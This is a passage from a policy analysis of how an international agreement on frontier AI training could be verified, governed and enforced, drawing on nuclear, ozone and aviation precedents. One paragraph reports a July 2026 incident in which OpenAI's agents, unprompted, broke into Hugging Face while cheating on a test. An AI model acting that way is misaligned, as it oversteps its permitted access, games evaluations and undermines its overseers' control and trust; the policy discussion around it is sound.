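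Separate devices on the network could instead record commitments for all the data passing between chips. These devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two governments could build them together in older factories and inspect every part. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of concentrated effort, though they say the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a related device, a secure processor sealed in a box with the AI chip, would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit.

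Some of this already works on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which they inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data. He gives no error rates, and all three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it is better evidence that the method protects privacy than that it resists cheating. Daley mentions later work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that work did not test a whole system against a hostile state.

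Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre, and it would have to be fairly large. Repeating 6 per cent of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 17 days. Baker and colleagues also list three unsolved problems: how to design tamper-proof enclosures for servers, how to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, and how to detect records designed to pass a partial check. They expect that a determined state could probably get round the hardware checks until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not yet been peer reviewed and draws partly on 18 expert interviews. Harack and colleagues reach a similar view, though, and rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

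Even with perfect hardware, limits on what models can do would be hard to verify. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board thinks verification should cover, among other things, a system's capabilities and whether developers tested it properly. A neutral data centre could prove that the right model was tested, but not that the test would reveal a dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests still immature.

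### People as a source of evidence

Checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies requires no new chips. These methods are also the main way to detect forbidden research, which may leave little trace in a data centre. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, whereas Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear.

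Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification, which they regard as largely independent. Three rely on people, and the other three are security features in chips, network devices and outside sensors. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have an 88 per cent chance, and the three human layers would have a 66 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative and probably too high, because a government that picks a small, loyal team weakens all three human layers at once. The hardware layers fail for different reasons, which is a good reason to build at least one of them even if the human sources seem to be working.

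### Resident inspectors and fewer sites

The Scher draft assumes that none of the advanced hardware exists yet and relies on inspectors instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work at any data centre where a developer trained a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developer would show them the training code, estimate the total compute and give them supervised access to the data. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission or demand changes. They could not take away data or storage devices, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

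Under the draft, states would gather chips into fewer places to make inspections manageable. Inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and the technical body could order a state with too many sites to consolidate further. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that a visit to one didn't expose the other.

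Scher and Thiergart defend this approach by arguing that access can often substitute for technology. That is true for detecting violations, but access also creates the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who reads a rival's training code will remember the useful parts, regardless of the rules on storage devices. Harack argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can check that a program keeps and transmits only what the task requires. Consolidating chips in a few known places would also mean that other countries could disable a violator's chips more easily. The draft counts this as a benefit, but a government that feared an attack would see it as a reason to refuse.

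Resident inspection would also take many people. The United States kept thirty inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory. At the same rate, a hundred AI sites would need 3,000 inspectors from each side. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors worldwide. Cameras would reduce the number needed, but inspectors would need more skill to read training code than to watch a gate.

### Staffing an AI inspectorate

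Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the staff an AI inspectorate would need with the staff of existing inspectorates. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The older inspectorates hire from fields with fewer private-sector alternatives. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected, and those companies might hire the people it had trained.

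The total salary bill would be a minor obstacle. Paying 300 engineers $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about a tenth of the cost of the chips in one 100,000-chip data centre at 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per H100. International organisations would find it harder to justify paying some staff ten times as much as others than to raise the money. They could reduce the number of highly paid staff by giving most of the counting and camera work to technicians and borrowing specialists from governments for short periods. The OPCW's rule that staff leave after seven years would be a poor model, because that organisation already loses much of its experience this way.

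Technical change would be harder to manage for AI than for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures date from 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues judge that the procedures still largely work, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate that had to renegotiate its procedures with every member would always be out of date, so its technical staff would need some power to revise them.

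The same set of treaties offers some guidance on whom the inspectors should work for. Two-party agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members used international ones in nearly half of cases. International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new organisation that would monitor power, chip exports and cloud use continuously, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The Scher draft departs from this pattern by inviting every country to join but giving the most sensitive inspections to the United States and China, because neither is likely to trust a secretariat with them. Past treaties can't show whether other members would accept this arrangement.

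Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the tools of nuclear safeguards one by one for guidance on AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would not give the job to the IAEA. They also want to avoid a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection requires one state to accuse another. In their plan, an unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically. The alarm would need careful tuning, because if each of 1,000 sites had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make 120 needless visits a year, and states would soon resent or ignore them.

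### Training over many sites, and smaller runs

Two technical trends could weaken all of these checks. One is spreading a single training run over several distant data centres, which Google was already doing with its Gemini models by 2024. If states could do this efficiently with small sites, inspectors could no longer ignore a site because it was too small for a forbidden run. The other is better algorithms, which let a smaller run reach the same capability. The computing that chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the power needed to train a model of given ability would fall almost fivefold a year. A run that needed 12 megawatts today would need about half a megawatt in two years.

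Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that both trends will continue and still think their system could work, because it checks what chips compute, whatever the site's location or size. This is a good reply for chips that have the monitoring hardware. It is weaker for old or missing chips that lack the hardware, which become more useful to a violator as algorithms improve. The research limits in the Scher draft are meant to slow that improvement.

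Daley suggests a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China could each train models of any size but would have to give advance notice of runs above a threshold and allow them to be monitored. An undeclared run would then be a breach, and each government would have less reason to fear a surprise. The agreement would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. It would also appeal only to governments that doubt a small lead would be decisive, since a country that was ahead and expected to win outright would gain nothing by warning its rival.

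Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, and future AI systems may be able to extract more from stored records than today's can. A government that fears this will release less data, its rival will become more suspicious, and the rival's legislators will demand more access. He proposes that the two sides test the equipment together before they negotiate, measuring both what it detects and what sensitive information it exposes. The tests would also have to measure how quickly the equipment reports a forbidden training run, because a report that arrives after the developer has finished and copied the model comes too late to stop the training.

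## Governing bodies proposed for frontier AI

Limits on AI training require someone with the authority to stop a forbidden run when an inspector reports it in time, and someone to lower the limits as algorithms improve. In September 2026, after heads of AI companies had warned about their own technology, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal work on AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. States have done so, but through bodies with very different powers. The OPCW can send inspectors into a country that objects, while the WHO can only make recommendations about smallpox research.

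### Tighter limits by majority vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally gave industrialised countries until the end of the 1990s to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. The negotiators expected the science to change, so they included a way to tighten the limits without a new treaty.

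Any party can propose an "adjustment" to the limit on a chemical that the protocol already covers. The other parties receive the proposal at least six months before they meet, and must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrialised ones. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, without needing ratification by any parliament.

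This is supranational authority over a narrow subject. A government that dislikes an adjustment must still follow it unless it leaves the protocol, which takes a year's notice. In practice the parties have agreed every adjustment by consensus, although the possibility of a vote probably discourages holdouts. In 1990 they replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to 1996.

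Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases, in 2016, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later. In an AI treaty with the same rules, lowering an existing cap on training compute would be an adjustment, but setting a first limit on inference would require an amendment. It would therefore help if the original treaty covered anything its drafters might later want to restrict, even if the initial limit had no effect.

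An adjustment takes at least a year because of the two six-month periods. That is a long time for an AI cap, since better algorithms keep making it less effective.

### Auditing countries instead of airlines

Civil aviation has a body with wider scope and weaker powers, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In late 1944 more than 50 countries met in Chicago to set rules for postwar air travel. According to [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter from the United Nations Foundation, the United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never resolved this, and left routes and landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. But they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and created ICAO to maintain common standards.

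ICAO's council, which has 36 member countries, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless most of ICAO's members reject it, and a country that can't or won't follow it may usually notify ICAO of the difference and keep its own practice. Making a standard typically takes about two years. National regulators license the airlines and inspect the aircraft, and since 1999 ICAO has audited how well each country's regulator does this.

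ICAO has no power to ground planes, and most of the pressure to comply with its safety standards comes from other countries. In 2015 it published a serious safety concern about Thailand, whose regulator had been licensing airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later did the same. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines, which could not expand abroad until foreign governments trusted the regulator.

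[Re]Group Playbook suggests an "ICAO for AI" where all countries would agree on safety rules, leaving disputes about chips and export controls to smaller groups. It also recommends handling accidents as aviation does. Pilots and airlines report near misses because investigators look for causes, and regulators punish gross negligence but not honest mistakes. AI companies might disclose more if a report did not automatically expose them to a lawsuit.

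A treaty that capped AI training would find it hard to separate safety from commerce as aviation rules do. Airlines that meet the same safety standards can still compete on price and routes, but AI companies compete largely on how capable their models are, so a cap on training would also restrict them commercially. Aviation is a better precedent for rules on testing, security and incident reports than for a cap on training.

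### The American-Chinese council in the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues would give the final say to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to limits and definitions. The council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the council if its members agreed, or attend its debates without a vote.

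If waiting would be dangerous, the draft lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners may keep unmonitored, or the boundary of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. For example, if a laboratory published a method that made training ten times more efficient, the Director-General could cut the training cap tenfold the same day. No existing arms control body could do this. But a single veto in the council would restore the old cap after thirty days, even though the method would still be public.

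Scher and colleagues say the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. If the research ban failed to slow the improvement in algorithms, an unchanged cap would become looser in practice with every year of deadlock. A government that wanted a looser limit could get one by blocking every proposal. The drafters could prevent this by making the cap fall each year unless both governments agreed to hold it steady. The schedule would sometimes be wrong, because progress is uneven, but neither government would gain by refusing to decide.

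The council also approves challenge inspections. If approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead. Scher and colleagues use that convention as their model, so they may not have intended the difference. Each government could still monitor the other with its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages.

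Countries outside the council would give up much more. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors, while France would have no such power over American or Chinese companies. The council could also amend the treaty with only its own members' agreement, while other parties could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Most foreign ministries would probably object to the amendment clause first. A note in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not well-versed in international law.

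### An "IAEA for AI"

Many proposals take the IAEA as their model. Its Board of Governors has 35 member countries. Thirteen hold seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The board decides most questions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though China and Russia voted against.

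The IAEA's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it can't compel a state to do anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that countries with a veto on the Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. The IAEA is also slow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the 2025 decision on Iran came years after the conduct it condemned. Stronger inspections, such as those under the Additional Protocol, take even longer to spread because each country decides whether to accept them.

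*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also argues that nothing in AI corresponds to the centrifuges and isotopes that nuclear inspectors can measure. This is true of a model's abilities, but inspectors can count chips and, with more work, estimate what the chips have done. An AI agency's board would therefore have stronger evidence for deciding whether a country had exceeded a compute limit than for deciding whether a model was dangerous.

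Some proposals for an IAEA for AI describe an agency much stronger than the IAEA itself. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". The IAEA has no comparable power to restrict how a country uses its reactors. A government that would accept an AI agency with the IAEA's powers might reasonably refuse this one.

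*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the usual objections to the model, including that there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many researchers therefore prefer to combine parts of several institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such plan, by Belfield, which has four parts: national rules that depend on the amount of compute, an inspection agency, a chip treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. A dispute in one body need not paralyse the others, but the chip treaty would be hard to enforce without the inspection agency.

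### Certified countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply the aviation model more directly. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

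The organisation could make these trade rules a condition of certification. The first few members would then have little influence, but each new member would close another market to non-members, making it more attractive to join. A certified government would keep its own regulator and admit auditors, which is a much smaller loss of sovereignty than the Scher draft requires. It would also lose some freedom to choose its trading partners.

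The ban on chip exports seems workable, since a handful of countries control the supply chain. The import ban would be much harder to apply. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used AI to design a pump, and a company abroad can deliver software without passing through customs. The plan also covers only civilian AI, as ICAO's rules cover only civil aircraft, so a government could train a dangerous model in a military programme and keep its certificate.

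Withdrawing certification from a very large country would be the system's hardest test. Thailand had to reform because its airlines needed access to foreign airports. If the United States failed an audit, other countries would have to give up American AI services and perhaps American chips, and many would keep buying them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by LaForge and Orr, who think that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, could make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. A large enough group might influence American companies even if the US government did not join, but it would have less influence over a company that earned most of its money at home or from its own government.

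### A general convention followed by protocols

A framework convention contains general duties and a procedure for negotiating detailed rules later, in protocols that each country can join or refuse. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether this two-step process would suit AI better than a separate treaty for each problem. Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

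Governments take on few obligations when they first join such a convention, so the process is easy to start but can easily stall. States agreed the Montreal Protocol only two years after signing its framework convention in Vienna. Climate negotiators took five years to follow their 1992 convention with the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to enter into force and which the United States never ratified. The convention on tobacco control dates from 2003, and its first protocol took effect in 2018.

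Only a few companies produced CFCs, and some were already developing substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but none has a substitute to sell if governments restrict its main product, so the climate treaties are probably a better guide to how long an AI protocol would take.

Negotiators can put some limits in the convention itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that has two risk thresholds. Above the "tolerable" level, only an international joint laboratory could develop a system. Above the "unacceptable" level, no one could develop it until adequate safety controls existed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) goes further and proposes a binding cap in the first treaty, with the parties negotiating an enforcement agency afterwards. The cap would be 10<sup>21</sup>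 FLOP, a thousandth of the Scher limit. Companies would have to stop early under this plan, but the parties would have no common inspectorate while they negotiated one.

### Duties that begin with a warning

A conditional treaty delays restrictions until there is evidence that they are needed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* proposes that member states, including at least the United States and China, promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come.

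An agreement to stop AI development if warning signs appear could attract governments that disagree about the danger. An official who thinks the signs will never appear gives up little by signing, while a worried one gets a commitment that doesn't have to be negotiated in a crisis. But if the signs do appear, the country with the best models will have the most to lose by stopping, and therefore a strong reason to dispute the evidence.

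The rule for combining the institutes' judgments would therefore be very important. Suppose five institutes each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model.

| Institutes that must agree | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a halt if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 23% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.1% |
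| All five | 17% | almost none |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the institutes judge independently. In practice, the institutes would use similar tests and make similar mistakes, and a government might put pressure on its own institute. Still, requiring unanimity would make the treaty nearly useless, and letting any single institute order a halt would give a rival government a way to stop everyone's work. A majority rule looks best, but under it a leading country might have to stop training even if its own institute voted against a halt.

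The institutes also lack reliable tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to show that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, training would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

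The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would have been a difficult case. No human had told OpenAI's agents to break in, which suggests a loss of control, but the agents were cheating on a test rather than trying to escape OpenAI permanently, and the company could still shut them down. OpenAI also took about a week after the attack to disclose its part, so the institutes would have needed a right to timely incident reports before they could vote on anything.

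Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, would partly address this by having some duties start immediately. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Inspectors would already be at work when a warning came, but governments would have to accept more obligations before seeing any evidence of danger.

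### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the rules | Who can block a decision | How fast rules can change | What a member gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | All parties, by two-thirds if consensus fails | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | At least a year | The right to refuse a tighter limit and stay in |
| **ICAO** | A 36-country council, by two-thirds | A third of the council, or most members afterwards | About two years | Little, since it can opt out of most standards |
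| **American-Chinese council** | The United States and China | Either of them | The same day for thirty days, then only by consensus | Other members accept rules and treaty changes they did not approve |
| **IAEA-type agency** | States by treaty, with a board judging compliance | No single state on the board, but any permanent member in the Security Council | Years, if each state must accept stronger inspections | The right to keep inspectors out |
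| **Certification of countries** | A new organisation of member states | Depends on its voting rule | About two years, if it works like ICAO | Some control over trade and secrecy about its regulator |
| **Framework convention** | The parties, in later protocols | Each state, for itself | Two years to more than ten | Little until it joins a protocol |
| **Conditional treaty** | States agree the trigger and safety institutes apply it | Depends on how many institutes must agree | Quickly, if the institutes recognise the danger | The right to continue training after a warning |

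Most of these bodies would change their rules too slowly. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, while the treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil requires a review at least once a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a sixth in two months and by two-thirds in a year. Only the emergency power in the Scher draft is fast enough for revisions every two months. A Montreal-style body could give its technical staff a similar temporary power and let members vote on the change at their next meeting, where no single state could overturn it.

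### Countries without a vote

Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other developing countries mostly use frontier models built elsewhere, yet may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, make a similar complaint about Asia and want decisions made through the UN, where every country has an equal seat. These governments may also want a different kind of body, since a council set up only to stop superintelligence would do little for a country worried mainly about fraud. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses how differently richer and poorer countries see the risks in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

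Adding seats to the council, the obvious remedy for the Scher draft, would also add vetoes. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of opposing a proposal, a council of two would pass 81 per cent of proposals and a council of ten would pass 35 per cent. The Montreal Protocol's double majority avoids this problem. An AI treaty could require one majority among the countries that make frontier models or the chips for them, and another among all other countries. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto. If it also included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, those three could outvote the United States and China, which neither would be likely to accept.

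Certification is fairer in principle because every country has to meet the same standards. But Bąk and colleagues point out that many governments in their region have no one able to evaluate a frontier model. A country could lose access to chips because it was too poor to employ regulators, even if nobody there was training anything dangerous. The organisation could avoid this by automatically certifying countries with no large clusters.

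### Companies and their regulators

Shaw and colleagues observe that a laboratory's decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. But a treaty binds states, so it can reach these companies only through national law and regulators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture a new AI institution, making it serve the companies it was supposed to control. According to the Mail & Guardian, some political and technology leaders already suspect that the biggest companies want rules that would protect their dominance.

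Even aviation's respected safety system can miss a dangerous design. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits regulators but doesn't check aircraft designs itself. An AI body that only audited governments could miss dangerous AI systems in the same way, and the problem would be worse if regulators had to depend on the companies for experts.

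The Scher draft is vulnerable at different points. Its technical body decides which training methods developers may use and can exempt activities such as medical AI, even above the main limit, which would give companies good reason to classify new models as medical. The mutual veto is useful here because China and the United States would each look closely at exemptions for the other's companies, but it would not help if companies in both countries wanted the same loophole. In a conditional treaty, the main risk is that safety institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so a right to enter and test would matter more than the voting rule.

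### Building a body in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty, which they don't expect governments to adopt all at once. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials, confidentially report their most important AI systems and data centres to each other every year, and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the equipment for verifying them. The council and its technical body would be established only after that.

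The US and Chinese governments have begun with part of the second stage. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee considers the hotline for AI accidents the one noteworthy agreement from their September 2026 summit, and thinks that emergency measures may be the least that rival countries can agree on. Although a hotline sets no limits, its operators would need to agree on what counts as an incident, and a conditional treaty would need a similar definition.

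A framework convention is designed to develop in stages. Certification can also grow gradually, from a few countries that trust each other's regulators to a larger group with trade restrictions. An IAEA-type agency could start with a voluntary register of chips and gain inspection powers later. The IAEA itself existed for more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present work. For a conditional treaty, governments would have to build the institutes and monitoring first, because some of the equipment could take up to five years to develop and a warning might leave only months to act.

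The cap on training is much harder to introduce gradually. If American companies stopped a year before Chinese ones, or the reverse, the side that stopped first would bear most of the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a similar question of sequence in 1946. The United States and China could avoid this problem by starting with a cap above any run that either had planned, and lowering it for both on the same dates. Each could then check whether inspections worked before the cap began to affect its companies.

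## Responses to violations

When inspectors report that a state has broken a limit, other governments have to decide what to do. Few treaty organisations can punish a state themselves. Most escalate the case in steps, which begin with a question to the accused state and can end with a referral to the UN Security Council.

### From a question to the Security Council

The IAEA's procedure is typical. Inspectors ask a state to explain something odd, such as uranium traces at a site it never declared. If the answers don't satisfy them, the agency's Board of Governors can vote that the state is not complying with its safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall" then report the state to the Security Council. But ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board decides how serious a breach must be and, in practice, how long to wait. The Council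 can demand compliance, order sanctions such as trade bans and asset freezes, and finally authorise force.

Responding in steps lets a state correct an honest mistake with little penalty, but it also gives a deliberate violator time. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

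Any of the five permanent members can veto action by the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but allows it to vote on sanctions or force against itself. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment in the case Nicaragua had brought against it. The Council therefore could not enforce an AI agreement against a permanent member, such as the United States or China, or against a country that a permanent member was willing to protect.

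Permanent members have had to enforce limits on each other by different means. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States protested for years and eventually said it would sign no new treaty on strategic missiles until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. The United States could wait six years because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no advantage, whereas a forbidden training run could be over in a month.

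### Iran's limits and its breakout time

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Besides accepting the ban on weapons modelling described earlier, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, and to keep no more than about 203 kilograms of the product. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The negotiators set these limits in combination so that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the agreement. Building the bomb itself would take more time.

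A rough calculation gives the same result. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Producing the IAEA's "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, or about 4,400 if Iran first uses up its permitted stock. If each old centrifuge performs 0.9 SWU a year, the time needed is

4,400 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) = 0.97 years

The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Starting from uranium at 60 per cent, Iran would need only about 60 separative work units (SWU), which the same machines could supply in five days.

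The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The agreement contained a penalty for an Iranian breach, but Iran's only remedy for a breach by the United States was to stop complying itself. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021. By June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

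### Sanctions that no veto could block

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", in case Russia or China one day tried to shield Iran with a veto in the UN Security Council. Any participant could complain of a serious breach. Thirty days later, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that resolution, so it would bring the sanctions back.

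In 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, but nearly every other Security Council member replied that it had lost the right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and they started the procedure on 28 August 2025. The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes this to the United States and Iran failing to agree on how to restore the deal.

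Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called the step invalid. The procedure could restore a legal duty to apply sanctions, but neither country accepted that it had such a duty.

The idea is still useful for AI, because it makes delay work against the violator. Under an agreement, chip deliveries to a member could stop 30 days after a complaint unless the governing body votes to continue them. Smaller members might accept this to get the chips. The United States and China would find it harder to accept, since each could cut off the other's supplies with a false accusation. The threat would also depend on there being supplies to cut off, and every round of American export controls reduces what China could lose.

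### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach over uranium traces that the agency had been investigating since 2018. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June American forces attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear site at Isfahan. The Security Council had not authorised the Israeli or American attacks. Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

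A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. After putting off its report to the Security Council three times, the Board voted for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Such a report should normally come before any use of force, but this one came fifteen months after force was first used. The vote was "an exercise in futility", according to Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

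The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. On 28 October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites since June 2025. But the agency knew far less about Iran than before. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the first attacks. By mid-November 2026 they could not say where the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,600 kilograms at lower enrichment were. The agency believed that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, nearly five bombs' worth, remained at one site. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had announced shortly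 before the first war.

Iran let inspectors into its undamaged power plant at Bushehr in September but kept them out of the bombed sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that this would continue until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the agency's request for access was meant to show how well American weapons had worked. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who confirms that uranium survived under a bombed building has also identified a target. An American offer of $20 million for information about the programme made the dispute worse, since Iran argued that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar objection to paying AI whistleblowers.

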